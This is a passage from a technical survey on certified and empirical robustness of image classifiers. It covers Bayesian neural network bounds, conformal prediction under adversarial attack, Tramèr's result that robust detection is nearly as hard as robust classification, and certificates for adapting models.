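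Their largest image classifier had 471,000 parameters and distinguished two kinds of traffic sign. At a budget of 2/255, they certified 53.8% of 250 images as correctly classified. But the network's clean accuracy was only 72% (the paper also gives 74%), which they acknowledge is too low for practical use. Without robust training, clean accuracy was 98%, but they could not certify any images.

The stated settings are hard to reconcile with these bounds. For MNIST, the method used five boxes that extended 2.5 standard deviations on either side of each sampled weight. An independent, normally distributed weight falls within such an interval at most 98.8% of the time. The probability of a box is the product of these probabilities over the network's roughly 100,000 weights, which is practically zero. A single box would have to extend at least 4.5 standard deviations on either side to contain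 half the posterior. The boxes may have been wider than stated, or the calculation may have differed from the published formula, but the figures need an independent check.

This difficulty does not arise for a network sampled by HMC, because HMC represents the posterior as a finite list of networks. Each box can then shrink to a single network with a known probability.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, confirm that boxes of a fixed size can give very small bounds when there are many weights. Their two algorithms start with a safe box and enlarge it until the safety check fails. One expands the box equally in every direction, measured in standard deviations, while the other uses the network's gradient to expand it further in the directions least likely to cause an error. They report bounds up to 40% tighter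 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but these are still bounds on P_safe, not on the averaged prediction.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A classifier can also express doubt by returning several labels. Conformal prediction does this in a way that guarantees how often the set contains the correct label. It works with any classifier and needs a separate group of labelled images for calibration:

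1. For each of n calibration images, compute a score that is high when the correct class looks unlikely, such as one minus its predicted probability.
2. Sort the scores. To allow an error rate of α, set the threshold τ to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new image, return every class with a score of at most τ.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, τ is the 90th lowest score. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the score of its correct class is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so the correct class has at least a 90% chance of being in the set. If τ is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. Probabilities of 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox" would give a set of "cat" and "dog". The guarantee holds on average over images, so coverage can be much lower for a particular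 class or kind of image.

An attack breaks the assumption behind this guarantee, because the attacker changes the new image but not the calibration images. If PGD lowers the probability of the true label, "cat", to 0.01, that label's score rises to 0.99 and the prediction set no longer contains it. If a network is confidently wrong on nearly every attacked image, its coverage on those images will be close to zero, whatever the target rate.

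Randomised smoothing can restore the guarantee by limiting how far an attack can move the score. Let h be any score between 0 and 1, and let H(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. A result that Cohen and colleagues cite shows that

|Φ⁻¹(H(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(H(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖/σ

Gendler and colleagues applied this idea to conformal prediction in 2022. They calibrate a threshold on the transformed scores of clean images, then raise it by ε/σ. If the correct class's score was below the original threshold before the attack, it must be below the raised threshold afterwards. The prediction set therefore contains the correct class at least at the target rate under any attack of Euclidean length up to ε.

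The raised threshold also lets in more wrong classes. Suppose an image's ten classes have smoothed probabilities of 0.45, 0.22, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. The original threshold admits any class with a probability of at least 0.2, and σ is 0.5. The set then grows like this:

| Guaranteed Euclidean budget | Lowest probability admitted | Classes in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 2 |
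| 0.25 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.033 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 0.002 | 10 |

At a budget of 1.00, the set lists every class, so it is certain to contain the correct one but gives the user no information. Coverage is therefore meaningful only together with set size. A budget of 1.00 is still smaller than the 1.74 that corresponds to the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10. More noise reduces the increase in the threshold but makes the images harder to classify, which can enlarge the set. The smoothed scores are estimated from a limited number of noisy copies, so a valid guarantee must also allow for sampling error, which enlarges the set further.

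The guarantee also does not prevent an attacker from deliberately enlarging the set. In the same example, an attacker with a budget of 0.50 might add any class whose original probability is above 0.002, and all ten classes are above that threshold. If the system passes images with large sets to a person, enlarging the set has the same effect as the attacks that make a classifier reject ordinary images.

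### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

Detecting an attack seems easier than finding the correct class behind it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is at most a factor of two in the budget, if computation is free. He calls a detector robust on an image if it accepts the clean image with the correct label and, for every version within ε, either rejects it or gives the correct label. A classifier that withstands attacks of up to ε/2 can be built from such a detector:

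1. Run the detector on the image received. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for any image within ε/2 that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has changed a photograph of a cat by up to ε/2. The detector accepts the original photograph, which is within ε/2 of the attacked one, so the search in step 2 will find an accepted image. That image may not be the original, but it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from it. Because the detector is robust up to ε, the label must still be "cat".

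The argument is familiar from error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

Searching for an accepted image is intractable when the detector is a neural network, so this classifier has no practical use. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data rather than computation currently limits robust classifiers, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. A claim of robust detection at 8/255 should then be as surprising as the same claim for a classifier at 4/255. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation at test time could make classifiers more robust, so an implausible implication makes a detection claim suspect but does not refute it.

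He applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a study did not report robust accuracy with rejection, he calculated a lower bound by subtracting the rates of classifier error, false alarms and missed attacks from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19% at a Euclidean budget of 4, so its claimed robust accuracy was at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that budget.

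The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. For the detector by Feinman and colleagues, the implied robust accuracy was at least 43%, while the best classifier had 36%. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded both of that detector's scores. On MNIST, another detector reportedly achieved at least 74% at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

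The same calculation would have raised doubts about Multi-Shield's result against an unaware attacker. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Multi-Shield had 92.7% clean accuracy and 91.8% robust accuracy at 8/255. This implies a classifier with at least 84.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison. The adaptive attack removed most of Multi-Shield's apparent robustness.

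The reduction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, a detector can reject any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. This detector is robust up to ε, but its clean accuracy may be only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy, because it also rejects clean images near a boundary. Chen and colleagues use the same idea in their rule of rejecting inputs close to the decision boundary.

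Certified results closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. Tramèr considers the comparison less informative for certified defences, because someone with unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. The theorem requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover patches measured by their area.

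### Certificates for meta-learned and adapting models

None of the meta-learned image classifiers or test-time defences described so far has certified predictions. Two theorems come closest. Kumano's theorem is about average robust accuracy on simplified data, so it does not certify the prediction for any particular photograph. Park and colleagues proved that a minority of malicious images can shift the median of a feature only by a bounded amount, but they did not extend this bound through the network to the predicted class.

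Randomised smoothing could certify some of these models, because its theorem holds for any function f, including a random one. For a few-shot classifier, f would be the network after it has adapted to a fixed support set. The certificate would cover changes to the query image but not to the support images, because changing those would change f. The classifier would also have to recognise noisy images, which may be difficult when it has seen only a few examples of each class.

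A purifier that handles each image separately could be smoothed together with the classifier behind it, but the self-supervised purifier that Croce and colleagues tested took 518 times as long per prediction as the fixed model. If certification slowed by the same factor, certifying a CIFAR-10 image would take more than two hours instead of 15 seconds.

Models such as Tent are harder to certify because their parameters depend on earlier images and their normalisation statistics depend on the rest of the batch. A certificate calculated with both held fixed would apply only to those values, so it would not cover an attacker who contributes other images to the batch, as Wu and colleagues' attacker did.
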